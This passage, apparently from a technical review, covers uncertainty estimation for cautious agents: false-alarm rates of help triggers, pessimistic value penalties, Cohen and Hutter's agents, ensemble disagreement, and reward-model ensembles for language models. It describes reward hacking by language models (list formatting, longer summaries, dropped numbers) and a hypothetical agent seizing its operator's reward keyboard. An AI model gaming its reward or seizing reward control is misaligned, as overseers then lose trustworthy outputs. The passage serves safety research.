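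On four simulated benchmarks, the better version of the detector averaged an AUROC of 0.78 for telling failed attempts from successful ones on unseen tasks. The best alternative, based on distances between internal features, reached 0.74. The average or maximum token uncertainty scored only 0.54 to 0.62 on the two benchmarks where it could be computed, which fits the poor results of the entropy threshold in INSIGHT. Token uncertainty seems to become useful when a classifier learns from labelled examples which patterns come before a failure. It is unclear whether such a classifier still measures epistemic uncertainty, because it may have learned the typical signs of a few common mistakes.

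*SAFE* calibrates its alarm thresholds on successful attempts only. Designers choose a false-alarm rate, and the method sets a threshold for each moment of an attempt so that the share of successful attempts that trigger any alarm stays within that rate. This guarantee holds for new attempts only if they resemble the calibration data.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests a monitor that keeps updating after deployment. It raised false alarms on 8.2% to 8.9% of successful episodes across its test suites, compared with 8.2% to 23.2% for the fixed limits from *SAFE*. When several changes combined and failures became common, the monitor's false alarm rate rose to between 19% and 37%. The monitor had to update only on successful episodes, because when it adjusted its threshold after every episode, false alarms dropped to 0.5% but it flagged only 29% of failing episodes, down from 94%.

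### When hazards are rare

Robot experiments usually include many failures. The results in INSIGHT imply that about 27% of steps in familiar conditions needed help. A robot good enough to deploy should need help much less often, so if its trigger had the same error rates, a larger share of its requests for help would be unnecessary.

Suppose a robot takes 100,000 steps, of which 100 are hazardous. A trigger catches 95% of the hazardous steps and wrongly fires on 5% of the safe ones. It makes 95 needed requests and 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995 unneeded ones, so fewer than 2% of its 5,090 requests are needed. Catching all 100 hazards would barely change that share. Only a lower false-alarm rate makes a real difference:

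| Safe steps that trigger a request | Total requests | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,090 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 1,094 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 195 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 105 | 90% |

The results in INSIGHT imply that the classifier trained on step labels flagged about 7% of the steps that needed no help. If the classifier's error rates stayed the same but only one step in a thousand needed help, its precision would fall from 80% to about 1%.

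Computer security has long had this problem. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that network intrusion detectors need very low false-alarm rates because intrusions are rare. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that most machine-learning detectors still have false-alarm rates of about 1 in 100, with rare exceptions as low as 1 in 1,000.

With 5,090 requests, the robot interrupts the human mentor about every 20 steps. Neighbouring steps are similar, so some requests would probably merge into longer interventions, but the mentor would still spend most of the time on situations the robot could have handled. A mentor who assumed that nothing was wrong would be right for 98% of requests. The trigger's 95% catch rate therefore helps little unless the mentor examines every request as carefully as the first.

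Hoque and colleagues measured some of the cost of interruptions in a study with ten people. Each participant helped three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With SafeDAgger, the robots interrupted 22 times on average, the participants found 18 pairs of cards, and the robots completed 3 tasks. With ThriftyDAgger, there were 8 interruptions, 33 pairs and 9 completed tasks. Participants also reported less frustration and mental load, which Hoque and colleagues attribute to less frequent switching. They model the mentor's burden as

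burden = number of handovers × (time lost in switching + length of each intervention)

so a few long interventions can cost less than many short ones. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) takes another route to fewer interruptions. Its exploring robots learn to send an alert only when help is likely to be useful and they can't make progress alone, and its user studies found that this reduced the operators' workload.

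A low share of needed requests can still be acceptable if the hazards are serious enough. In the example, the trigger makes about 53 unneeded requests for each hazard it catches, so it is worth using if preventing one hazard is worth more than 53 interruptions. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, derive a general version of this calculation for alarms that stop a robot and restart its task:

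highest acceptable false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (average saving per failure / cost per false alarm)

where p is the share of attempts that would fail. In their simulations, even an ideal detector that spotted every failure immediately could afford false alarms on only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. Standard measures of detection and timing approved the real monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, yet none of the 15 comparisons based on cost favoured using a monitor over never intervening.

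An alarm must also come while the failure can still be prevented. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues took 66 failed attempts by one robot policy and tried again from saved moments in each attempt. Only 14 attempts contained a moment from which the robot was likely to succeed by continuing. A scripted recovery movement raised the number to 34, and a human mentor might have saved more. In these simulations, the robot failed only by running out of time, and the cost model counts only time and restarts. The risk of breaking a vase could justify many more false alarms.

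## Why both depend on the same estimate

A pessimistic agent and an agent that asks for help can both rely on the same estimate of epistemic uncertainty, so an error in that estimate can cause both to fail. Suppose an ensemble of four networks estimates the value of each action. For a familiar action, the estimates are 5.0, 5.1, 4.9 and 5.0, with an average of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 0.07. The agent also considers a novel action whose true value is −10, but none of the networks has any data about it.

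If the four estimates for the novel action are 9, 2, −6 and 7, their average is 3 and their spread is 5.8. With a penalty weight of 1, the action's pessimistic value is 3 − 5.8 = −2.8, compared with 4.9 for the familiar action, so a pessimistic agent rejects it. An agent that asks for help when the same spread exceeds a threshold of 1 calls the mentor. In this example, the average alone is low enough to rule out the novel action. If every estimate were 5 points higher, the average would be 8, and the pessimistic agent would reject the action only because of the penalty.

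Now suppose the estimates for the novel action are 8.0, 8.1, 7.9 and 8.0. Their spread is 0.07, the same as for the familiar action. Any penalty weight lowers both values equally, so the novel action stays 3 points ahead. Any threshold low enough to make the agent ask for help with the novel action also makes it ask for help with the familiar one. The agent takes the novel action expecting 8 and gets −10.

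Pessimism and asking for help tend to miss the same hazards if both use the same uncertainty estimate, so combining them may add little protection. If each missed one hazard in ten and they failed independently, only one in a hundred would get past both. With a shared estimate, the combined miss rate can stay close to one in ten.

Data alone do not determine what a learner predicts for a new case. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this by counting. After three observations of a function that turns a whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range, 19¹⁶ functions still fit, and for any unseen input they divide equally among the 19 possible outputs. A learner's prediction there depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions it brings to the data. Networks with the same design and training method share much of that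 bias, so the four networks can agree about a case none of them has seen without having any information about it.

### One posterior for two decisions

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealised agent that combines pessimism with asking for help. The agent considers a set of world-models. Each gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, based on the agent's action and everything that has happened so far. The agent updates a posterior over these models at every step.

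To choose an action, the agent ranks the models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until they cover more than a share β of its belief. (This β is unrelated to the penalty weight of the same name.) It then looks for the policy with the best worst case among those models. The value of that worst case is

Y = max over policies of ( min over the top models of the policy's value )

where values are discounted averages of future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

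Suppose the coffee robot has two models left. Under the first, which has a posterior probability of 90%, nobody minds a broken vase. Under the second, which has 10%, breaking the vase ends all reward. Reaching through the vase is worth 0.9 under the first model and 0 under the second, while reaching around it is worth 0.6 under both. An agent that averaged over the models would value reaching through at 0.81 and break the vase. With β = 0.95, Cohen and Hutter's agent has to include both models, so reaching through has a worst case of 0 and the robot goes around. With β = 0.85, the first model's 90% is enough by itself, so the robot leaves out the second model and breaks the vase.

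The rule for asking uses the same posterior. The agent also keeps a second posterior, over possible policies of the mentor. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random, according to their probabilities, and computes X, the value of following that policy in that world. It also draws a positive random number Z, for example one between 0 and 2. The rule is

ask if X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0

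If the sampled mentor policy is worth 0.8 and the agent's pessimistic value is 0.6, the gap of 0.2 gives a 10% chance of asking. In an unfamiliar situation the top models tend to disagree, which lowers the pessimistic value, widens the gap and makes the agent more likely to ask. If every course of action is worth 0 under at least one of the top models, the agent always asks.

The agent's posterior over world-models affects both how it acts and whether it asks for help, while its posterior over mentor policies affects only whether it asks. In Cohen and Hutter's design, pessimism keeps the agent safe but discourages exploration, so the mentor demonstrates behaviour that the agent would otherwise never learn.

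### What the agent guarantees

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's in the limit, and the probability of asking for help tends to zero. The agent can also surpass its mentor. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2. The agent ends up picking heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

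Their safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. The agent might cause E by its own action before the mentor ever does, but

probability that this ever happens ≤ (1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model and c is a constant that depends on E. The bound approaches zero as β approaches 1.

The proof relies on a twin of the true world-model, which matches the true model exactly until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation made before E can distinguish the two, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at c. If β is high enough, the twin is always among the top models, so any policy that would immediately cause E has a worst case of 0. The agent then takes another action or, if every policy has a worst case of 0, asks the mentor. It is as if the ensemble in the first example always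 contained one network that predicted disaster from a novel action, so the four estimates near 8 would never be enough to show that the action was safe.

The designers can include the right twins in the set of models without describing E, as long as they know how much computation would be enough to recognise it. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If c and w are both 0.01, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of at least 0.999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone for a while first, so that the evidence raises the probability of the true model. If this raised w to 0.9, a β of about 0.9999 would be enough.

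The guarantees also require the set of world-models to contain the true one. The performance results further assume that the mentor's real policy is among those the agent considers, and that real rewards stay above some fixed positive minimum. Without that minimum, the agent could keep asking for help because its pessimistic value is 0. The assumption about the true world is almost harmless if the set includes every world-model that a computer program could simulate, but the posterior is then intractable. Cohen and Hutter consider the agent tractable only when the set of models is very simple, and a simple set is less likely to contain the true world.

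In a plain-language post with the same title as the paper, Cohen (2020) writes that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. A more pessimistic agent also needs more observations before it starts to act. Cohen warns that approximations that make the agent practical might ruin the safety results.

In an informal example from the paper, an operator enters an agent's rewards at a keyboard. In one of the agent's models, reward depends on the operator's satisfaction, and in another it depends on which keys are pressed. An agent that trusted the second model might seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that kept both models would expect little reward from seizing it, because the first model predicts an unhappy operator. But if the first model were missing from the top set, pessimism would give no protection, just as the penalty did nothing when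 all four networks agreed.

### Closer links between caution and asking

A later agent links the two decisions more directly. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that tries to act as its mentor would instead of maximising reward. It considers the most probable models of the mentor's policy and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. The remaining probability is its chance of asking for help.

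Suppose one model predicts that the mentor will go around the vase with 70% probability and stop with 30%, while another predicts 20% and 80%. The imitator takes each action with the lower of the two probabilities, so it goes around with 20% probability, stops with 30% and asks for help with the remaining 50%. If the two models agreed completely, it would never ask. The same disagreement makes it less likely to act and more likely to ask, so asking has no separate trigger to adjust.

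In one experiment, the imitator learns to imitate a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their taste. The imitator started with about half a million possible policies, including the true one. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run and no client quit. Most steps required no recommendation, and it asked for help on about 4% of those that did.

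Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, return to maximising reward. In their design, real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows rewards as low as −L. An agent that has learned to expect high rewards has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. If p is its probability that the lowest reward will start now and last forever, then

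value ≤ 1 − (L + 1) · p

The agent picks the policy with the highest expected value, and a mentor takes over whenever that value falls to −1 or below. With L = 99, a p of 2% is enough for the mentor to take over.

The agent uses one value both to choose its actions and to determine when to stop acting. It also hands over control to its mentors at random times, so that it can learn from them even when it wouldn't otherwise ask for help. In the version Ebtekar and Cohen analyse, the chance of starting such an episode is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. They criticise the 2020 agent because its performance results hold only in the limit and its safety bound also depends on the complexity of the environment. They prove convergence rates for their own agent, but it isn't computable either.

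### What each use demands

Pessimism and help triggers can use the same score, but they are vulnerable to different errors in it. A penalty has to be large enough for whichever action the optimiser picks. Suppose each action independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being both overrated and assigned too little uncertainty. A trigger that checks one random action would find such an action 0.1% of the time. But if the optimiser compares 1,000 actions, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated in this way, and its inflated value makes the optimiser likely to choose it. Jin and colleagues' theorem therefore requires the penalty to cover the errors for all actions at once.

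A trigger's score must rank the situations that call for help above the rest. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) studies a similar problem in classifiers that may decline to answer. Adjusting all confidence scores without changing their order can improve calibration, but it does not fix ranking errors, so it cannot help a classifier that is confident about the wrong cases.

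When uncertainty scores rank actions correctly but are too small, increasing the penalty's weight does not always solve the problem. Suppose a familiar action has an estimated value of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while a dangerous one has a value of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. An agent that asks for help when uncertainty exceeds 0.15 would ask only about the dangerous action. A pessimistic agent would need a penalty weight above 30 to reject it. At that weight, the agent would also reject an action with a value of 6 and an uncertainty of 0.16, even if that value estimate were accurate.

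Other errors harm only the trigger. If the owner changes the kitchen lighting, the uncertainty estimate for every action might rise by 1. The penalty then lowers all values equally, so the robot makes the same choice as before, but with a trigger threshold of 1 it asks for help at every step. The table compares several such faults, assuming that the designers do not readjust the penalty weight.

| Fault in the score | Effect on a single pessimistic choice | Effect on a help trigger |
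|---|---|---|
| All scores are 100 times too small | The penalty almost disappears | None, if the designers reset the threshold to match |
| All scores are too high by the same amount | None | Too many requests at a fixed threshold |
| A dangerous action scores like a familiar one | The agent may choose it | No request |
| A good but unfamiliar action scores high | The agent may reject it | A request, and perhaps a useful answer |

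The claim of a common bottleneck is strongest for the third fault, the one in the example of the four estimates near 8, because only that fault leaves the agent unprotected under both methods. An error in overall scale or level can disable one method and leave the other working.

Even the ranking standard is harder to meet than it looks, because the agent's own choices determine which situations the trigger has to rank. If the optimiser favours actions that the ensemble confidently overrates, it steers the agent towards situations where the trigger is least likely to fire. A trigger that ranks randomly chosen situations well may therefore do worse in use.

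Designers can also compute the two scores separately, for example by basing the penalty on an ensemble of dynamics models and the trigger for asking for help on disagreement among policies. Separate scores may fail in different places, so each could catch some of the other's errors. But if both come from the same recordings of clear tables, which contain no vases, their failures are unlikely to be fully independent.

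### What an answer adds

Asking gives the agent new information, whereas pessimism only changes how it uses the information it has. If the novel action were worth 20 instead of −10, an offline agent that rejected it would keep rejecting it. Jin and colleagues note that their penalty is the exploration bonus of online reinforcement learning with its sign reversed. The bonus leads an agent to try actions it knows little about, which tends to reduce its uncertainty, while the penalty keeps the agent away from them.

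A mentor can reduce an agent's uncertainty without the agent taking the risk itself. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives this as the reason to ask when some errors can't be repaired. If the mentor reaches around the vase, the robot learns that this works and no longer needs to know how bad breaking the vase would be.

Unneeded requests may therefore become rarer as the agent learns, while an excessive penalty in offline learning remains harmful. Asking also helps when every available action is unfamiliar, because an agent that relies on pessimism alone can only pick the action it estimates to be least bad. This is why Cohen and Hutter's agent asks for help when its pessimistic value is 0.

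### Safe and useful together

An agent that doesn't need to be useful can be safe without estimating its ignorance. A pessimistic agent could refuse everything, as long as refusing is safe, and a help-seeking agent could ask at every step. Cohen and colleagues prove separately that their imitator's requests for help become rare. That proof makes the imitator's other guarantees interesting, since on their own they would be, as the paper acknowledges, "easily fulfilled by an imitator that always queried".

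The no-free-lunch argument of Ebtekar and colleagues explains why the useful middle ground is hard to reach. A learner that gave equal weight to every function that fits its data would be completely uncertain about every unseen input. A new mug would get as high a penalty as a vase, and both would trigger a request for help. A learner with strong assumptions can act on new inputs, but it may be confidently wrong about some of them. A good uncertainty estimate needs assumptions that let the agent generalise from one mug to another, but not from a clear table to one with a vase on it.

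Suppose an agent meets 1,000 situations, of which 100 are novel, and 10 of those are dangerous. If its uncertainty estimates were random, it would have to ask for help in 900 situations to catch nine of the ten dangers on average. If they identified novel situations perfectly, it would catch all ten with 100 requests, though 90 of those requests would still be unneeded because those situations are safe.

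A pessimistic agent with the same detector would avoid the ten dangers but might also pass up 90 harmless opportunities. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their own agent has this limitation. It does not distinguish good novelty from bad, so it can't reach an outcome that requires more skill than its mentors have. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, but their safety guarantee applies only to events that the mentors never cause.

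## Ensembles: measuring ignorance by disagreement

Most of the penalties and several of the help triggers described so far get their uncertainty score from an ensemble. The standard version, a deep ensemble, is a set of copies of one network trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Training brings the copies' predictions closer together only where there is data, so elsewhere the predictions should still depend on the starting weights.

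Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, analyse value networks in the limit of infinite width, where the mathematics becomes tractable. For a single round of training, their result amounts to

prediction at x = Σ cᵢ · yᵢ + [ f₀(x) − Σ cᵢ · f₀(xᵢ) ]

The sums run over the training examples, yᵢ is the target for example xᵢ, and f₀ is the network's output before training. The weight cᵢ depends on how similar x and xᵢ are for a network of this design. The first sum is the same for every member, so all the disagreement comes from the bracket, which is the part of the random start that fitting the data did not remove.

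Suppose an ensemble of linear models, whose untrained outputs have a standard deviation of 1, is trained on a single example, a clear table. The members' disagreement about a new table is then √(1 − c²), where c is the new table's similarity to the clear one. If a table with a vase on it has a similarity of 0, the disagreement is 1. At a similarity of 0.9 it is 0.44, and at 0.99 it is 0.14. The disagreement depends on how unusual the input is for this network design. The training targets and the true answer for the new table don't affect it, so it doesn't measure how wrong the prediction is.

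Members with the same design treat the same inputs as similar, so if a vase has little effect on one member's output, it has little effect on the others'. They also share the faults of their data, such as its labellers' bias. Language models usually share their pretraining too, the long first phase in which a network learns from large amounts of text. Members that start from one pretrained network share most of their starting weights, which removes much of the randomness that disagreement depends on.

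### Disagreement that shrinks with size

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes an "epistemic uncertainty collapse" that can occur even when the ensemble members are independent. Suppose a designer trains many networks, sorts them into groups, averages the predictions within each group and measures how much the groups disagree. As the groups grow, each group's average approaches the average over all the networks that the training procedure could produce, so the disagreement between groups falls toward zero.

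The earlier example with two hypotheses shows how fast this happens. If half of all possible networks give "yes" a probability of 99% and the other half 1%, single networks have a mutual information of 0.92 bits. Between groups of two it is 0.46 bits, between groups of twelve about 0.06, and between groups of a hundred about 0.007. The individual networks disagree as much as before, as the identity that Kirsch uses makes clear:

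total disagreement = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

The first term on the right shrinks and the second grows to replace it, but a score that compares only the group averages does not measure the second term.

Kirsch tested this on 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The classifiers are Wide-ResNet-28-1s in the paper's main text and appendix, but ResNet-50s, a larger design, in one caption. He grouped them in seven ways, from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve, and used the disagreement between groups to detect photographs of house numbers from another set, SVHN. As the groups grew, the disagreement scores for house numbers moved towards zero and the AUROC for detecting them gradually fell. The fall was modest, but Kirsch points out that a difference of this size is enough to separate the best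 detectors from simple baselines.

Part of the fall in disagreement may have occurred because larger groups left fewer groups to compare. A small regression task avoids this problem by keeping the number of groups at ten. Disagreement still shrank in that task as the groups grew from 1 to 64 networks, even far from the four training points.

Few designers would group networks this way on purpose, but the experiment matters because Kirsch suspects that a single large network does something similar internally. Its layers add up the outputs of many units, which may average away differences as a group of networks does. If so, an ensemble of wide networks would behave like an ensemble of ensembles.

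To look for this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and made their hidden layers up to 128 times wider. The unfamiliar inputs were pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. In the table, AUROC measures how well each score separates clothing from digits, and the gap is the average mutual information for clothing minus the average for digits.

| Width | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, total entropy | Gap in mutual information |
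|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.824 | 0.833 | 0.188 |
| ×2 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.194 |
| ×8 | 0.842 | 0.847 | 0.144 |
| ×32 | 0.847 | 0.851 | 0.099 |
| ×128 | 0.848 | 0.851 | 0.100 |

The gap fell by almost half, but the signal ranked the pictures slightly better, as measured by AUROC. Total entropy, which includes aleatoric uncertainty, was the better detector at every width.

A help trigger would therefore work just as well on this task if its designers reset the threshold for each width, but a penalty weight that was barely large enough for the narrowest network would have to nearly double for the widest. Kirsch studied classifiers, so the effect on value networks may be larger or smaller. Ranking can also get worse. Kirsch reports a 2024 finding by Fellaji and Pennerath that detection became significantly worse for similar ensembles trained on CIFAR-10.

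The cause is also uncertain. Kirsch connects the shrinkage to the theory of infinitely wide networks and writes that every member converges to the same function in that limit. The analysis by Ghasemipour and colleagues contradicts this. In the infinite limit, the weights cᵢ are the same for every member, but the starting outputs f₀ are still random, so some disagreement remains away from the data.

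Kirsch's remedy is to extract an ensemble from a single large network. For the digits, he started with one network of width ×64 and trained ten masks, each selecting some rows and columns of its weights. The training favoured masks that differed from one another but still classified the training digits well. The resulting sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. This saves a lot of training, but the comparison ensemble was itself wide and so had already lost much of its disagreement. The sub-networks also did worse than the original network when Kirsch used total entropy to detect clothing.

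Kirsch used a simpler method for large pretrained image classifiers, which average over regions of the image just before they give an answer. He removed that step and treated the regions as members of an ensemble. With up to 49 regions, their disagreement identified misclassified images better than the original network's entropy did, but calibration was worse. Much of the advantage disappeared after a standard correction to the confidence scores. Regions may also disagree because the object fills only some of them. Kirsch calls the results "mixed but promising" and acknowledges that they do not prove that internal averaging causes the collapse.

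### How many value networks are enough

An agent that optimises against an ensemble puts it under more strain than a fixed test set does. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, studied how large an ensemble has to be to withstand this. Their method, SAC-N, trains N value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates in the Q-learning target. If the estimates follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

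expected lowest estimate ≈ average estimate − z(N) · σ

where z(N) is about 0.6 for 2 networks, 1.6 for 10, 2.3 for 50 and 3.0 for 500. Adding networks is thus a way of raising the penalty weight, but an expensive one, since going from 10 networks to 500 only doubles it.

SAC-N needed very large ensembles for the simulated hopping robot. On recordings from a half-trained policy, the ordinary algorithm with two value networks scored 0.8 on a scale where an expert scores 100. SAC-N scored 100.3, but it needed 500 networks to learn stably. Other data sets for this robot required at least 200. On recordings that covered a policy's whole course of training, five networks or fewer were enough.

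An and colleagues traced the problem to the slopes of the value functions. All the networks fit the same recorded actions, so they agree there. Moving a short distance k away from a recorded action, in direction w, gives

variance of the estimates ≈ k² · (variance of the networks' slopes in direction w)

Suppose every value network in the coffee robot's ensemble predicts that reaching faster raises the value by 3 per unit of speed. At two units above the recorded speed, every estimate has risen by 6. The networks still agree, so the robot speeds up without any penalty. If the slopes were 3, −2, 1 and −4 instead, the estimates would spread out quickly. If the slopes agree in even one direction, the optimiser can move outside the data along it without being penalised.

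Their second method, EDAC, adds a training term that pushes the networks' slopes at recorded actions to point in different directions. It needed fewer than 50 networks on the hopper tasks. Across 18 tasks with three robots, it averaged 85.2, against 84.5 for SAC-N and 73.7 for CQL, an earlier method that directly lowers the values of unrecorded actions. EDAC did much better than SAC-N when data were scarce, scoring 52.1 against 9.5 with only 5,000 recorded steps of people turning a pen in a simulated hand.

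However, the extra disagreement in EDAC comes from the designers' choice of how strongly to push the networks apart, not from evidence. The push is the same whether a nearby action is safe or dangerous, so it makes the agent more cautious about leaving the data in general but doesn't help it identify which departures warrant caution.

### Shared and independent targets

SAC-N and EDAC, like many other methods, train every value network towards the same target, which already includes a penalty for uncertainty. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that sharing the target can turn this penalty into a bonus.

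Straight lines are enough to show how. Suppose the robot has recorded reaches at speeds 1 and 2, and each value network draws a line through its two targets. Its estimate for speed 3 is then

value(3) = 2 · value(2) − value(1)

Because of the minus sign, lowering the value at speed 1 raises the estimate at speed 3. If the agent is uncertain about what follows each reach, it might lower the shared target by 4 at speed 1 and by 1 at speed 2. The estimate at speed 3 then changes by −2 + 4, so pessimism raises the estimated value of an untried action by 2. All the networks fit the same two targets and therefore give the same estimate at speed 3, so there is no disagreement to subtract there.

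With independent targets, each network learns from its own estimate of what follows, and the agent subtracts the disagreement only at the end. If the networks' targets have standard deviations of 4 and 1 and vary independently, their estimates at speed 3 have a standard deviation of √(4² + 2²), or about 4.5. The average doesn't change, and the agent subtracts 4.5 from it. A standard deviation can't be negative, so subtracting it never produces a bonus.

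Ghasemipour and colleagues generated small random tasks with linear value functions to check how often the fault appears. In 221 of 1,000 runs, the shared-target penalty turned into a bonus for at least one action.

They then tested their own method, MSG, which uses independent targets, on mazes in which a simulated four-legged robot must reach a goal. The recordings show the robot running along arbitrary paths, and it gets a reward only near the goal. On the two largest mazes, MSG scored 72.6 and 71.4 with 64 networks, and 46.8 and 58.2 with four. IQL, the best earlier method, scored 39.6 and 47.5. Versions with shared targets failed completely on the mazes, whether they used 4 or 64 networks, although their code differed from MSG's by only two lines.

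The results on easier tasks are less clear. On the running and hopping robots, MSG did about equally well with 4 networks and with 64. With 4 networks, the version that took the lowest estimate as a shared target matched MSG, but with 64 it became much worse on 7 of 12 data sets. An and colleagues had found that larger ensembles of the same general kind helped. They used different ensemble sizes for different tasks, which may explain part of the conflict.

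Independent targets do not help when the data lack the relevant experience. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that when the recordings showed only expert behaviour, MSG needed an additional rule that lowers the values of the policy's own actions relative to recorded ones. They suggest that an ensemble can't predict the value of bad actions if its training data contain none.

Training with 64 full networks was also about nine times slower than with one. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three designs that need less compute because the members share most of their weights, including one with a common network and a separate final layer for each member. Such designs work well for ordinary prediction, but they failed with most settings on the mazes.

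### Reward models for language models

Weight sharing is harder to avoid in language models, which are too large for most developers to train several times. Developers often train them with a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to score new ones. The language model learns to produce high-scoring answers, including answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong. Researchers call this reward hacking, and an ensemble of reward models is an obvious defence against it.

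In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that disagreement within such an ensemble was a poor guide to where its errors were. The ensemble's members scored summaries of online posts and news articles. Each started from the same pretrained network with its own random final layer, and learned from a different random half of the comparisons.

In one experiment, Gleave and Irving used the ensemble to repeatedly pick the most informative of 16 comparisons for people to label, up to 4,096 labels in all, but it learned no more than it would have from random choices. In another, they took the correct probabilities from a model trained on all the data, so they could measure every error exactly. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. The correlation rose modestly with more members and larger networks, but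 giving the members different data made no significant difference.

The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated, so a developer who checked only calibration would have missed the problem. Gleave and Irving suspect the shared pretrained network caused it. The members stay close to that network, which lets them learn from few labels but also keeps them similar to one another.

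Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested that suspicion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models for a task had almost the same accuracy on familiar data but differed far more on new outputs. When two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, they gave the top score to different answers more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining agreed more, and so overrated the same answers.

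Separate pretraining also made better ensembles. In one test, the reward models selected the best of several candidate summaries, and a larger reward model compared it with an ordinary summary. The selected summary scored higher 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining and 90% with five pretrained separately. During reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores eventually fell in many runs while the training score kept rising. This happened least often with separate pretraining.

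The method of combining the ensemble's scores made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the plain average with the average minus the standard deviation, which is the penalised value that pessimistic agents use. The plain average usually performed best or close to it, and the penalty helped only slightly, with smaller models on one summarisation task. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from averaging out individual errors rather than from penalising disagreement.

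Eisenstein and colleagues also reached a more negative conclusion than Coste and colleagues, who had argued in the same year that ensembles effectively reduce reward hacking. Coste and colleagues had used artificial preference labels, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human ones.

Later work has tried to make ensembles diverse with fewer computing resources. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a comparison of two kinds of ensemble whose members share a large network. In one, only the final layers differ between members, while in the other each member has its own LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights spread through the network. The adapters gave better protection against reward hacking. This fits the results with value networks, where ensembles did better when their members had less in common.

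Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution can make reward hacking worse. They use "caution" to mean keeping a language model close to a reference model during training on recorded preferences, not penalising uncertainty. They trained a model at three levels of caution, then trained each version further against the average score of three reward models. Their measure of damage, which compares that score with accuracy on school mathematics problems, rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as caution increased.

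This is weak evidence, since it comes from one task and three settings. Three numbers in random order rise steadily one time in six, so the perfect rank correlation can't support the reported significance of p < 0.05. The measurements also conflict with the proposed explanation that caution lowers the entropy of the model's answers and moves them away from the reward models' training data. Entropy was nearly the same in all three versions, and the most cautious version's answers were the closest to that data, contrary to the paper's conclusion. Average disagreement did rise, from 1.80 to 2.09. But the training maximised the average score, so the experiment doesn't show what a penalty on disagreement would have done.

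### Errors that every member shares

Even separate pretraining left some reward hacks untouched. Eisenstein and colleagues followed several of them during reinforcement learning with an ensemble of five separately pretrained reward models:

- A model trained to be helpful began to write lists. About 8% of the answers in the human data had this form, for preferred and rejected answers alike, but the share rose to roughly 50%.
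- A model trained to summarise online posts doubled the length of its summaries and copied much more from the original text.
- A model trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which made them harder to fault but less informative.

The changes appeared with both the ensemble and its individual members, because all five reward models scored them highly. People had favoured slightly longer summaries in the preference data, and optimisation turned that slight preference into a large change. As with the four matching estimates near 8, neither a disagreement penalty nor a help trigger would react.

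Shared data can also hide such errors from the evaluation. The larger reward model used to judge the results was trained on the same preferences as the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues detected more reward hacking when they used a separate language model that had not been trained on those preferences.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the shared errors to the way ensembles extrapolate. Members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers, where small differences in training change how an answer is rated. Optimisation can push a language model far beyond that boundary, where every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction. They expect the same weakness in other methods that don't account for distance from the data, including epinets, which are small networks added to a large one to estimate its uncertainty. They recommend work on methods that explicitly represent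 how far the model's outputs have moved from the preference data.

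## Bayesian approximations and networks trained to report uncertainty

An ensemble compares a handful of networks that all fit the data. Bayesian inference would, in principle, compare every possible setting of a network's weights. It starts from a prior, which gives each setting w a probability before any data arrive, and adjusts that probability according to how well the setting explains the data D:

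posterior(w) ∝ probability of D given w × prior(w)

To make a prediction, the learner averages over all the settings in proportion to their posterior probability, and their disagreement is the epistemic uncertainty.

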